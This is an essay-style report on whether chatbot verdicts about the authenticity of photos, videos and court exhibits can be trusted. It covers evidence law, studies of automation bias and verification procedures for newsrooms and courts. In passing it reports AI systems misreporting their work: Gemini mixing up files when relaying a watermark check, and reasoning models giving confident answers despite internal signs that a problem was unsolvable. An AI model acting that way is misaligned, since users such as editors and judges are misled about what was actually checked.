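In US law, "authentication" is much less demanding than a forensic examination. Under Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party must offer enough evidence "to support a finding that the item is what the proponent claims", as quoted in Quinn Emanuel's *Adapting the Rules of Evidence for the Age of AI* (2025). The judge need only decide that a reasonable jury could find the doorbell clip genuine, even if the judge is not convinced. The homeowner can usually meet this test by testifying that the clip came from the doorbell and shows what happened. The jury then decides whether the clip is genuine.

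The low bar made sense when faking a video took skill and money. It also assumes that people in court can spot a fake, or at least know when they can't. Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier tested this by asking 1,783 adults, including judges and lawyers, to sort 28 images, videos, audio clips and texts into authentic and AI-generated. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), participants did slightly but significantly worse than chance. They tended to accept synthetic images and audio as authentic and to dismiss genuine video and text as fake. Legal training did not help, and participants were most confident about the kind of material they judged least accurately.

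Sorting isolated clips is harder than judging an exhibit in a trial, where the jury also hears from witnesses. But the study still gives reason to doubt that a judge can safely check a chatbot's verdict by looking at the picture again.

### Rule 702, Daubert and Frye

The requirements are stricter when an expert testifies. Under Rule 702, the expert's opinion must help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. A 2023 amendment made explicit that the party offering the expert must show all this to be more likely than not.

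Federal judges assess forensic methods under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision. The Court suggested asking whether the method can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, what its error rate is, what standards control its use, and whether specialists generally accept it. Judges weigh these factors, but a method need not satisfy every one, so judges sometimes admit methods that would not satisfy the presidential advisers.

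Some states, including New York and Washington, still use the older *Frye* test, which considers only general acceptance. It dates from 1923, when a federal appeals court excluded the result of an early lie detector that measured blood pressure. According to Quinn Emanuel, a Washington court in *State v. Puloka* excluded a video that the defence had enhanced with AI, because the method lacked general acceptance among forensic video analysts.

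The two tests can give different results. A newly validated chatbot method with a low measured error rate might pass *Daubert* before enough specialists had adopted it to satisfy *Frye*, while a popular but poorly tested method might pass *Frye* more easily than *Daubert*. At present, a general chatbot's opinion about a video should fail both.

Experts can also rely on a chatbot without presenting its answer as their method. The judge in *Weber* objected to this, but the judge in *Harbor Freight* allowed it because the expert's opinion had other support. The other side can at least question the expert about it. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* describes a multimillion-dollar lawsuit in which an expert used ChatGPT to help write his report and it worked against him.

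#### The witness who is not an expert

Suppose the homeowner tells the jury, "I asked ChatGPT and it said the video was real." Rule 702 does not clearly apply, because the homeowner is not offering an expert opinion. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin argues that no rule squarely prevents a victim or police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). The same would be true of testimony that ChatGPT judged a video authentic.

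Bellin proposes treating a chatbot's statement as hearsay. Hearsay is testimony about what somebody said outside court, offered to prove that the statement was true. Courts generally exclude it, but they make exceptions for more trustworthy kinds of statement. Bellin thinks this framework could also separate good AI evidence from bad.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the group of judges and lawyers that drafts amendments to the federal rules, by contrast thinks hearsay law probably does not fit, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. It sees the problem as one of reliability, as with expert evidence. The committee's approach seems better suited to a verdict on authenticity. The important facts are the method's error rate and the material used to test the method, and the hearsay exceptions were not written with either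 in mind.

A judge can still exclude the homeowner's remark under existing rules, for example because it would mislead the jury more than it would help. But because no rule clearly decides the matter, exclusion depends on a lawyer objecting and a judge agreeing.

### Two unfinished federal rules

The committee's proposed Rule 707 would apply the requirements of Rule 702 to AI output that a party offers without an expert, if a human witness would need to be an expert to give the same opinion. The version the committee published in 2025 covered "machine-generated" evidence, and many of the more than 70 written comments on it complained that this phrase was too broad.

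People also disagreed about whether the courts needed the rule. Some commenters saw no current problem, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association argued that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. One worry was that the rule would encourage this practice, but Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

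In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules revised the draft but decided not to send it forward. The new version specifically covers artificial intelligence and would require notice to the other side. An expert would ordinarily have to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in exceptional circumstances a judge could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

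The draft's explanatory note comes close to the scientific requirements. It tells judges to consider:

- whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case;
- what records the system keeps, and whether anybody can reproduce or audit the output;
- whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it;
- whether the opponent has enough information about how and why it works.

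The note advises judges to reject a system's result in most cases if nobody can explain how the system reached it, but a party can overcome this with studies that show a low error rate. Chatbots would need this exception because even their developers cannot fully explain a particular answer. Under the draft, a chatbot would need a good record on similar exhibits, not just a plausible explanation of details such as shadows.

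#### The deepfake draft

Rule 707 covers output that everyone knows came from AI, such as a chatbot's verdict. A separate draft, Rule 901(c), covers exhibits that may secretly be AI-made. *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI Generated Evidence* (Grossman and Grimm, 2025) makes the same distinction.

Under Rule 901(c), a party who calls an exhibit a deepfake would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it was fabricated with generative AI. The party offering the exhibit would then have to persuade the judge that it was more likely than not authentic. The homeowner's testimony would not ordinarily meet that burden, because a good fake can fool even a witness who was there.

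Could a chatbot's "fake" verdict satisfy the first stage on its own? Let π be the share of comparable exhibits that are fake. For a "fake" verdict to make fabrication more likely than not, the checker's likelihood ratio must exceed:

(1 − π)/π

The ratio must be above 19 if one exhibit in 20 is fake, and above 99 if one in 100 is. Nobody knows the true share, and judges do not usually calculate this way, but a checker with a ratio of 9 would fall short in both cases unless the challenger had other evidence. Daniel Capra, the committee's reporter, has proposed a list of eight items that could help a challenger, such as inconsistent timestamps, a missing original file and gaps in the record of who held it. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, points out that at most two of them describe what someone can see or hear in the exhibit.

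The second stage has a loophole. The judge would decide it as a preliminary question under Rule 104(a), where the rules of evidence, except those on privilege, do not bind the judge. The revised Rule 707 applies to evidence "presented at trial", so a party might be able to show the judge a chatbot verdict that the jury could never hear. The judge could and should give that verdict no weight, but would first have to know how little it proves.

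The committee has held back Rule 901(c) because few courts have faced disputes over deepfakes. In a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, 15 of 931 judges reported that a party had challenged a photograph, video or recording as a deepfake. Brinsa notes that the survey could not include fakes that nobody questioned. One judge mentioned a federal case in Texas in which an informant's fabricated recordings led to an indictment, though nobody has established that AI produced them.

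#### Where the drafts stand in late 2026

Neither rule is in force. The committee that supervises the drafters sent Rule 707 back for further study in June 2026, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put its earliest possible start more than three years away. On 15 October the drafters heard from a panel of deepfake experts. Brinsa reports that Shira Anderson, a policy counsel at OpenAI, told them she did not believe a scientific method for detecting AI images would exist in the future. Hers was one view on a panel that also included forensic specialists, but she works for a company whose chatbot people ask to detect such images.

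In late November, Wang, Cerrone and Sevier said both drafts were still under consideration, but Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. For now, federal judges have to rely on Rules 901 and 702 and their general power to exclude misleading evidence.

Canadian judges are also working with existing law. The Canadian Judicial Council advises them not to accept a claim of fakery just because the technology exists, but also not to dismiss it without considering it (Lee, 2026, *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*). In *R. v. Medow*, an Ontario court rejected unsupported claims that somebody had manipulated police body-camera footage. Ontario is now drafting civil rules on AI-generated evidence (Wilbur, 2026, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated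 evidence*).

### England and the European Union

English criminal courts have no separate rule for AI evidence. Under their practice directions, a judge assessing an expert's reliability can consider the quality of the data, the validity of the methods, and whether the expert took proper account of the margin of uncertainty. Since October 2023, a statutory code of practice for forensic science in criminal cases has added requirements on validation and competence. A court may take a breach of the code into account, but a breach does not automatically make evidence inadmissible.

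Guidance for judges in England and Wales on their own use of AI, first issued in 2023 and revised in 2025, warns that chatbots can give inaccurate answers and that forgers can use AI to make text, images and video. It treats AI as a poor source of new information that a judge cannot verify independently. A chatbot's verdict on whether a disputed exhibit is authentic is usually information of this kind, since a judge who could verify it would not need the chatbot.

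English courts are also paying more attention to experts. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, November 2026) reports an instruction that follows a recommendation by the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure. Disclosure lets the other side ask what the chatbot contributed, but it does not validate the chatbot's answer.

The EU's AI Act regulates the companies that supply AI systems and the organisations that use them, rather than what evidence a court may admit. Its high-risk category includes most systems intended to help police or prosecutors evaluate the reliability of evidence, and most of those intended to help judges research and interpret facts and law. Suppliers must declare how accurate these systems are, keep technical records, and design the systems so that people can oversee them. They must also enable the people overseeing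 a system to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

A general chatbot may not be subject to these duties, because the classification depends on the purpose its supplier intends. A detective who asks ChatGPT about a video does not make the chatbot a product for evaluating evidence. But an organisation that changes a general system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk can take on the supplier's duties. A police force that officially adopted a chatbot for checking exhibits might therefore have to meet those duties.

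The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind. The Act's requirements on accuracy and oversight are also more general than a forensic validation. A supplier could honestly declare an average accuracy that gives a court little information about how well the system performs on a dark, compressed doorbell clip.

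### One verdict against the requirements

Suppose a detective uploads the doorbell clip to a general chatbot and asks whether anyone has tampered with it. Without calling any other tool, the chatbot answers, "I see no signs of manipulation." The table compares this verdict with the requirements of forensic science and the main legal tests.

| Requirement | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Validation on similar known samples | Not met | Published tests cover portraits, damaged goods and crisis footage, but apparently not doorbell clips |
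| Measured error rate | Unknown | Rates measured on other material may not apply, and a newer model may behave differently |
| Repeatability | Not met | The detective asked once, and chatbots can change their verdict on the same item |
| Reproducibility | Unknown | The company may have changed or withdrawn the model by the time of the trial |
| Documented procedure | Not met | No accepted protocol fixes the prompt, the settings or the number of attempts |
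| Examination of the original file | Unknown | The software may have reduced the clip or removed its metadata without telling the detective |
| Competent examiner | Not met | The detective has no training in video authentication, and the chatbot has passed no proficiency test for it |
| Conclusion stated as strength of evidence | Not met | The answer does not indicate how often the chatbot would say the same about an edited clip |
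| Openness to independent testing | Met | Outside researchers can buy access and publish their results, although they cannot inspect the training data |
| General acceptance by specialists | Not met | No forensic body appears to endorse the practice, and Anthropic warns customers against using Claude to detect fakes |
| Notice and a chance to challenge | Unknown | This depends on whether the detective keeps the conversation and the prosecutor discloses it |

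The one criterion marked "met" has some value, because makers of specialised forensic software do not always let outsiders test their products. It means that somebody could measure how well the chatbot does this task, which would be the next step.

Several of the failures come from how casually the detective used the chatbot. A laboratory could use a model it can download and keep, fix the prompt, run every clip several times and record the results. It could then test this procedure on clips of known origin. If the procedure raised no false alarms on about 300 genuine clips, the laboratory could claim a false alarm rate below 1%. It would need a similar number of edited clips to measure how many the procedure missed. If a trained examiner also reported the results as likelihood ratios, most rows of the table could change to "met", but the laboratory would in effect have built a dedicated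 detector out of a chatbot.

A fixed version of an existing dedicated detector usually gives the same input the same score, and its maker may have published error rates. But the detector still needs validation on the relevant kind of material, such as legal Spanish in the Colombian case.

If the chatbot relays a watermark check, a court has to consider errors in both the check and the chatbot's report of it. Google has published error rates for the SynthID decoder, but a court should still ask whether anyone independent has confirmed them. The chatbot can also misreport the result, as Gemini did when it mixed up files. A lawyer can avoid that risk by using the public checker directly and saving its output.

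A defender of chatbots could object that judges and jurors wouldn't meet the requirements in this table either. Participants in Wang, Cerrone and Sevier's study did worse than chance, and jurors don't have to show an error rate. If a chatbot is right more often than judges and jurors are, excluding it may make verdicts less accurate.

This is a good argument against trusting anyone's eye, but a weaker one for admitting the chatbot's answer. Jurors hear the rest of the evidence, and lawyers can argue to them about what a shadow means. A chatbot's answer comes from outside that process and may carry more weight than it deserves. Instead of relying on either jurors or a chatbot to judge the pixels, the court can ask for better evidence, such as the doorbell, the original file and the company's server records. Wang, Cerrone and Sevier recommend combining technical screening with such inquiries,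 without treating any single tool as decisive.

### When a chatbot is only a lead

The best defence of the detective is that the chatbot provided only a lead. Police act on anonymous tips, hunches and gossip without needing a validation study. The detective would not offer the chatbot's answer in court, so on this view the requirements for evidence do not apply.

The defence holds when the chatbot points to something that people can check without trusting it. Suppose it flags a six-minute jump in the hallway clock between two frames. The examiner can look at the clock in those frames and compare them with the original file. If the jump is there, the frames prove it, and the prosecutor can present them without mentioning the chatbot. If it is not, the check has wasted only a few minutes. A chatbot with a poor error rate can therefore still be useful here.

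That reasoning does not hold when the lead determines whether anybody checks at all. If the chatbot reports "no signs of manipulation," the detective has nothing to look for and may not send the clip to an examiner. If it calls a victim's genuine video fake, the detective may drop the complaint. The detective may sincerely regard the answer as a lead in both cases, but no later step would catch the mistake.

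A lead can also contaminate the evidence that is supposed to confirm it. In 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed, after facial recognition software matched his driving licence photograph to a blurry image from a shop's camera. The match report carried a warning in capital letters that it was only an investigative lead and not grounds for arrest. Police then put Williams's photograph in a line-up, and a security contractor who had seen the theft only on the shop's video picked him out. Her choice was not separate confirmation, because Williams was in the line-up as a result of the match, and the software had probably matched him because he resembled the thief. A chatbot's verdict could influence a forensic examiner in a similar way.

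Judges have even less freedom to use a chatbot for leads. The American Bar Association's model code of judicial conduct, on which most states base their own rules, bars judges from investigating the facts of a case independently. A judge who privately asks a chatbot about an exhibit seems to be doing that, and the parties cannot challenge the chatbot's answer if they never hear about it. It is safer for a judge who doubts an exhibit to say so in open court and let the parties bring the original file or an examiner.

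Newsrooms are not bound by any of these rules, and an editor with ten minutes cannot commission a forensic report. The defence still works for them under the same condition. An editor who uses a chatbot's suggestion to find the agency's 2019 original no longer needs to rely on the chatbot once the original is found. An editor who publishes because the chatbot found nothing wrong has relied on its verdict, even if the newsroom describes it as something else.

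## Which working procedures reduce over-reliance?

People accept fewer of a machine's wrong answers if they have to think before taking its advice, if they saw it fail during their own training, or if its reply points to something they can check quickly. Standing warnings and orders to verify have mostly failed. Even the better remedies leave many errors, and researchers have hardly tested them on journalists or judges. A newsroom or court is therefore safer with a procedure that uses the chatbot only to find things to check and does not need its verdict.

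### Thinking before accepting

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports an online experiment in which 199 people looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the carbohydrates. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others were given a "cognitive forcing function", a step that made quick acceptance harder, such as waiting for the suggestion or choosing for themselves first.

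| Help given | Right ingredient, all questions | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Suggestion with a forcing step | 57% | 27% | 48% |

With the forcing steps, people accepted about a quarter fewer of the AI's wrong answers, and overall accuracy did not fall. But on the questions the AI got wrong, they still did much worse than people who had no AI. The different forcing steps produced similar results, so the experiment does not show that deciding first is better than just waiting.

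People rated the AI as more complex when it came with a forcing step. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that users often find the most effective steps frustrating or cumbersome, so an editor with a bulletin due in ten minutes will be tempted to skip them. Staff satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a procedure works, because in the meal experiment the people who trusted the AI most followed more of its wrong suggestions.

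Once people have made their own decision, adding further aids to a model's advice seems to help only partly. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), 400 people answered logic questions and estimated quantities from images, then saw a language model's advice and answered again. The advice came with a disclaimer, with its uncertain parts highlighted, or with the answer left implicit. These aids reduced over-reliance but generally did not make people better at accepting good advice and rejecting bad. In some conditions, people became more confident after making the wrong choice about whether to follow the model.

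An editor's first judgement also has to rest on better evidence than the picture's appearance. In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, people judged particular deepfakes better after receiving feedback on them, but they still repeated old errors and made new ones. The editor would do better to decide first what evidence would confirm that the picture shows Station Road this morning.

### A second person

Adding a second person did not reduce over-reliance in one of Skitka's flight-simulator experiments. She compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. In each pair, a co-pilot helped monitor the same instruments while doing multiplication problems. The pairs missed as many unannounced events and followed as many wrong instructions as the students working alone.

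Berger and colleagues tested a different arrangement, in which one person and the AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who never sees the AI's answer, breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this with existing answers from their ten datasets, one of which covered deepfake videos. The arrangement was on average 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice, and it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

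If each person is right with probability *p*, the AI with probability *q*, and their errors are independent, the accuracy of this arrangement is:

*pq* + *p*²(1 − *q*) + *p*(1 − *p*)*q*

If each person is right 65% of the time, this method gives the right answer 83% of the time with a tool that is 90% accurate, and 70% of the time with one that is 60% accurate. In the earlier example, where one person received advice and often resisted it, the figures were 74% and 67%. But if people are only guessing, the method is right 55% of the time with the 60% tool, which is worse than copying the tool. It is therefore a poor choice for synthetic faces that people cannot tell from real ones.

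Berger and colleagues' tie-breaking arrangement also makes the AI's mistakes more dangerous. When the AI was wrong, the arrangement was 11.9 points less accurate than giving people advice. The tie-breakers rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time, far less often than people who had already given their own answer. The gain came from accepting more of the AI's correct answers. A good AI gives many of those, but a chatbot judging a new kind of fake may not.

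Even if people in a newsroom agree that a picture is a real photograph, its caption may still be false. A colleague helps more by looking for the original or calling the sender while the editor does something else.

### Warnings, training and accountability

Skitka's experiment also tested three kinds of briefing on its 144 students. She told one group that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges, and a second that they must. She taught the third about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. The third group followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for the first group and 3.31 for the second. Telling students that they must check made no significant difference, nor did adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen. None of the changes reduced omission errors.

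Doctors and medical students who use ChatGPT always see a notice under the chat window, similar to that "Verify" prompt. After a randomised trial on medical decisions, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) concluded, in the words of their title, that *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*.

Seeing an aid fail can reduce over-reliance more than a warning does, but the effect may be narrow. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. They warned all the students that the aid could fail. For half of them, the aid also raised no alarm for two of the ten faults during training.

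When the aid later missed a fault in the test, 18% of the students who had experienced such failures also missed it, compared with 80% of those who had only been warned. The next time the aid missed a fault, the two groups did about equally well, presumably because the students who had only been warned had learned from the first failure. The percentages are rough because the analysis included only 23 students.

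The training did not help with wrong diagnoses, and 74% of all students followed one. Of that 74%, a fifth had looked up all the information they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. Checking is therefore not always enough, since people can have the contrary evidence on screen and still follow the machine. An earlier experiment by the same group found the reverse. Students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully, but were no more watchful when the aid was silent.

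A newsroom exercise should include each kind of chatbot error that staff are meant to catch. One picture could be a fake that the chatbot calls genuine, and another a real photograph that it calls AI-generated. A third could be a real photograph with a false caption that the chatbot fails to flag.

General lessons about AI do not make people immune to automation bias. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT. Those who received advice with deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those who received error-free advice. All the physicians had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether they would have done worse without it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that training and instructions cannot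 prevent automation bias. Consistent with this, Skitka's best-trained group still followed 43% of the wrong instructions.

The evidence on accountability is mixed. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students looked for targets in a simulated combat task. They made more errors with an aid that was right 60% of the time than with one that was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among students whom the experimenters held accountable. But when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed accountability on airline pilots, it had no significant effect. The pilots may already have felt responsible, and editors and judges may too.

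Telling people that they are responsible for a decision may not reduce over-reliance. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) had people shortlist job applicants with an AI system. Participants who learned that the system could make errors checked its recommendations more thoroughly, but those who learned that they were responsible for the decision did not. A newsroom could instead require editors to name the evidence that links a picture to its caption. A missing check would then show up as a blank line in the notes.

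### Explanations that are quick to check

An explanation reduces over-reliance if checking it is much easier than doing the task alone. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers as often with an explanation as without one. In harder mazes, where an explanation saved them more work, they accepted fewer wrong answers when they had one. They also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation was simpler or when a correct answer earned them more money.

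Other research suggests that the effort a task takes affects how much people over-rely on AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), cites an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's errors when doing so took extra work. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that hints helped when, for example, they narrowed a long text to one possibility. On tedious questions, people could use even a wrong hint as a shortcut instead of reasoning carefully.

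An editor has good reason to ask a chatbot what a shop sign in a picture says, because the editor can check the answer in seconds by enlarging the sign and looking up the shop. But checking a chatbot's claim that the reflections look natural takes about as much skill as judging the whole picture.

Asking a chatbot to argue both sides of a claim can prevent some errors but cause others. Si and colleagues showed some of their fact-checking volunteers ChatGPT's explanations of why a claim was true and why it was false. This raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, to 56%, on claims that ChatGPT's ordinary explanation got wrong. But accuracy fell by 14 points, to 73%, on claims it got right, because ChatGPT could also argue convincingly for the wrong side.

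Other volunteers saw ChatGPT's explanation together with the Wikipedia passages it was based on. When the explanation was wrong, they were right 43% of the time, 11 percentage points less often than people who saw only the passages. They also took slightly longer. The groups were small, but it seems safer to read the source before the chatbot's explanation.

### Checking a picture without a verdict

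A newsroom can usually investigate a picture without asking any software whether it is real. For the photograph of the flooded underpass, an editor would take these steps, running several at once if colleagues are free:

1. Find the earliest copy. The editor runs a reverse image search on the whole picture and on a distinctive part of it, then opens the oldest results. A copy from 2019 disproves the caption, but finding no older copy does not prove it, because the original may never have been online.
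2. Contact the source. The editor asks the sender who took the picture, where they stood, and whether they can send the original file and the frames taken before and after it. Someone who copied the picture from elsewhere will usually struggle to provide these.
3. Match the place and time. The editor compares the bridge, road markings and shopfronts with maps and street-level photographs, and the weather and shadows with conditions that morning.
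4. Look for independent footage. Two people who filmed the road from different positions are good evidence. Ten accounts that posted the same file still amount to one source.
5. Send someone, or call someone who is already there, such as a shopkeeper or the fire service.

The last step, calling a local source, can be the fastest. CJR reports that two popular X accounts, one for war news and one for financial news, shared a fake photograph of an explosion at the Pentagon. The financial account gave its source only as "Twitter sources". The photograph caused a stock market dip before the local fire department debunked it. A call to the department could have prevented the mistake.

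Detectors can add to these steps. Emmanuelle Saliba helped develop NBC's verification protocol and later joined GetReal, a company that sells AI detection. She told CJR that GetReal's tool is one "layer of confirmation" within a broader system.

In August 2023, the Associated Press told its staff to treat the output of generative AI as unvetted source material. Under that rule, staff would have to check a chatbot's verdict that a picture is genuine, as they would any other claim. For suspicious pictures, AP recommended identifying the original source, running a reverse image search and looking for similar reports from trusted media. It told staff not to use an item if they had any doubt about its authenticity.

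The New York Times's principles of May 2024 required any use of generative AI in the newsroom to start with facts its journalists had vetted and end with an editor's review. Two years later, the newspaper still published an AI summary as a quotation, so a sound rule does not guarantee that people follow it. The principles also predate the watermark checks in Gemini. These checks make it harder for staff to tell a chatbot's opinion from a tool's result.

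### Questions about a suspect exhibit

Courts can ask much the same questions, and they can also order people to answer. In *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts*, Heaton, Cleary and Navin describe a Florida woman who spent two days in jail after her former boyfriend allegedly used AI to fabricate text messages from her. She said no one had verified the evidence. Prosecutors dropped the charges eight months later.

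A judge who is given a screenshot of messages should first establish who made it. That person can testify about which phone it came from and when the messages arrived. The judge can then ask who has held the phone and the image since, and whether anybody could have changed them. The parties can check for alterations by comparing the screenshot with the messages on the phone itself and with any backup. They can also look for corroboration on the alleged sender's phone or in records from the phone company or messaging service.

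A record of who held an item covers only the time since the first person listed received it. Heaton and colleagues cite a scenario from Judge Erica Yew of California in which a forger gives a county clerk a false vehicle title and, after the clerk files it, obtains a certified copy. Every step after the clerk received the title is in order, but the title was already false. If the title matters, the judge needs to ask where the clerk got it.

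Heaton and colleagues also warn that a forensic investigation of every disputed voicemail or screenshot could severely delay the courts. A judge can reasonably reserve expert examination for items that could change the outcome and are still in doubt after simpler questions. In US federal courts, Rule 706 lets the judge appoint a neutral expert and, in most civil cases, divide the fee between the parties.

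The National Center for State Courts has published bench cards, short guides for use in court, that suggest questions about suspected AI evidence. Judges may need to ask these questions in plain language, because most AI-generated evidence so far has come from people without lawyers. In the Florida case, the questions would have come too late for the woman unless the police had asked them before arresting her.

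### The ten-minute case

The following procedure applies these findings to a case where an editor has ten minutes before a bulletin. Nobody appears to have tested it as a whole, and the timings are only a guide.

1. In the first minute, the editor saves the file and writes down the claim: "This photograph shows Station Road flooded this morning." The editor marks it "not established" and notes what evidence would change that.
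2. For the next three minutes, the editor runs reverse image searches while a colleague calls the sender and then a business on Station Road. An editor working alone makes the calls first. If the 2019 original turns up, the check is over.
3. For two minutes, the editor uses a new chat to ask a chatbot for leads. If a watermark might help, the editor uses a public checker directly.
4. For three minutes, the editor follows the best leads on maps, in weather reports and in other people's footage.
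5. In the last minute, the editor crosses out everything in the notes that rests only on the chatbot's word and decides from what is left.

The chatbot's questions should have answers that the editor can check without trusting it:

| What to ask the chatbot | How to check the reply |
|---|---|
| What do the signs and number plates say? | Enlarge them and read them |
| Which details could show where this is? | Compare each one with a map or street-level photographs |
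| What search terms might find an earlier copy? | Run the searches and open the results |
| Who could confirm a flood on this road? | Call them |

The chatbot may not establish whether AI made the picture, whether somebody altered it, or whether it shows Station Road this morning, but it may offer a verdict anyway. The editor therefore writes down the state of the evidence first. Telling the chatbot to be sceptical is not a dependable safeguard. In Liu and Gao's study of software security, instructions did not reliably stop models from accepting false assurances. Checking each assurance separately raised one model's accuracy by 12 points and a second model's by less. An editor can likewise check the chatbot's claims one at a time against sources outside the chat.

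The editor should keep the original file, its web address and the exact version uploaded to the chatbot. The editor should also record the full prompt, the name of the model, the time, the complete reply with its links, and any repeated attempts. The Intercept lost its prompt and could not reconstruct what had happened. Lawyers should keep the same record, especially since the judge in *Weber* held that they must disclose AI-generated evidence.

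If the ten minutes end without an answer, the editor leaves the picture out of the bulletin. The editor can still report the flood if the fire service confirms it, using a map or a picture whose origin is known. If nobody confirms the flood, the editor doesn't report it yet.

An unverified picture is sometimes newsworthy because of its effects, for example when it has led a rail operator to stop trains. The editor can then report that the picture is circulating, what effects it has had, and what the newsroom has and has not confirmed. If the audience needs to see the picture, a label across it is more likely to be included in a screenshot than a caption below it. The newsroom can accurately say "We have not been able to establish where or when this was taken", but calling the picture "fake" would add another unsupported claim. The report should not cite a chatbot's assessment that the picture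 is real or fake.

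## How should a chatbot signal that it is unfit to give a verdict?

When an editor uploads an unverified photograph, the chatbot should list the checks the software ran and those it did not, then name the quickest check that could settle the question. It should not declare the photograph genuine or fake. The evidence for this is indirect, because most relevant studies tested how people react to warnings and confidence ratings on factual questions, not on pictures. But they show fairly clearly that a general disclaimer or a percentage is not enough.

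Developers can choose from six designs and combine them. For the photograph of the flooded underpass, the editor might see:

| Design | What appears on the screen |
|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't determine whether this photograph is genuine." |
| Standing disclaimer | A line under every reply: "AI can make mistakes. Check important information." |
| Stated confidence | "I am 80% confident that this is a genuine photograph." |
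| Scoped finding | "The checker found no watermark from Google's tools. It does not look for other companies' marks." |
| Detector outside the chat | A link to a separate checking page, which shows its own result |
| Hand-off | "Run a reverse image search, and ask the sender for the original file." |

### Refusing a verdict

When a chatbot declines to answer, researchers call it abstention. A developer can program the chatbot to abstain when the model's confidence in an answer is too low, or to abstain on certain kinds of question regardless of the model's confidence.

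A confidence threshold works only if the model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) distinguishes this ability from calibration. A chatbot that judges 75% of pictures correctly and reports 75% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but an editor cannot tell which quarter of its answers to doubt.

On realistic factual questions, a model typically gives a right answer a higher confidence score than a wrong one in 70% to 85% of comparisons. At that level, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers can mean losing more than half of the right ones. A model that answered 75 of 100 questions correctly and 25 incorrectly would then give at most about 37 right answers and 2 wrong ones, and would decline the other 61 questions. Users would probably find such a chatbot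 useless, which may be why most leading models rarely decline to answer.

Models also answer many questions that nobody could answer from the information given. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 such questions. One asks how much of a drug to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the versions without it. They often gave a definite answer even after expressing uncertainty in their written reasoning.

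*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models had internal signals that a problem was unsolvable, but often gave the user no sign of this. Both studies used text questions and models that are now old, so current chatbots may do better or worse on pictures.

A developer can bar a chatbot from answering certain kinds of questions without needing a good confidence score. For example, no inspection of an image's pixels can establish that a flood happened this morning, so the developer can bar the chatbot from giving that verdict. But an editor who is refused a verdict may instead ask whether the reflections look natural, and treat "yes" as the answer to the original question. A bare refusal also gives the editor no next step.

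### Standing disclaimers

A standing disclaimer is easy to add and does not depend on the model detecting a risk. That independence is also its main weakness, because the same line appears under right and wrong answers and cannot help an editor tell them apart. OpenAI (2025) describes ChatGPT's notice to check important facts as "independent of model responses" in the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave.

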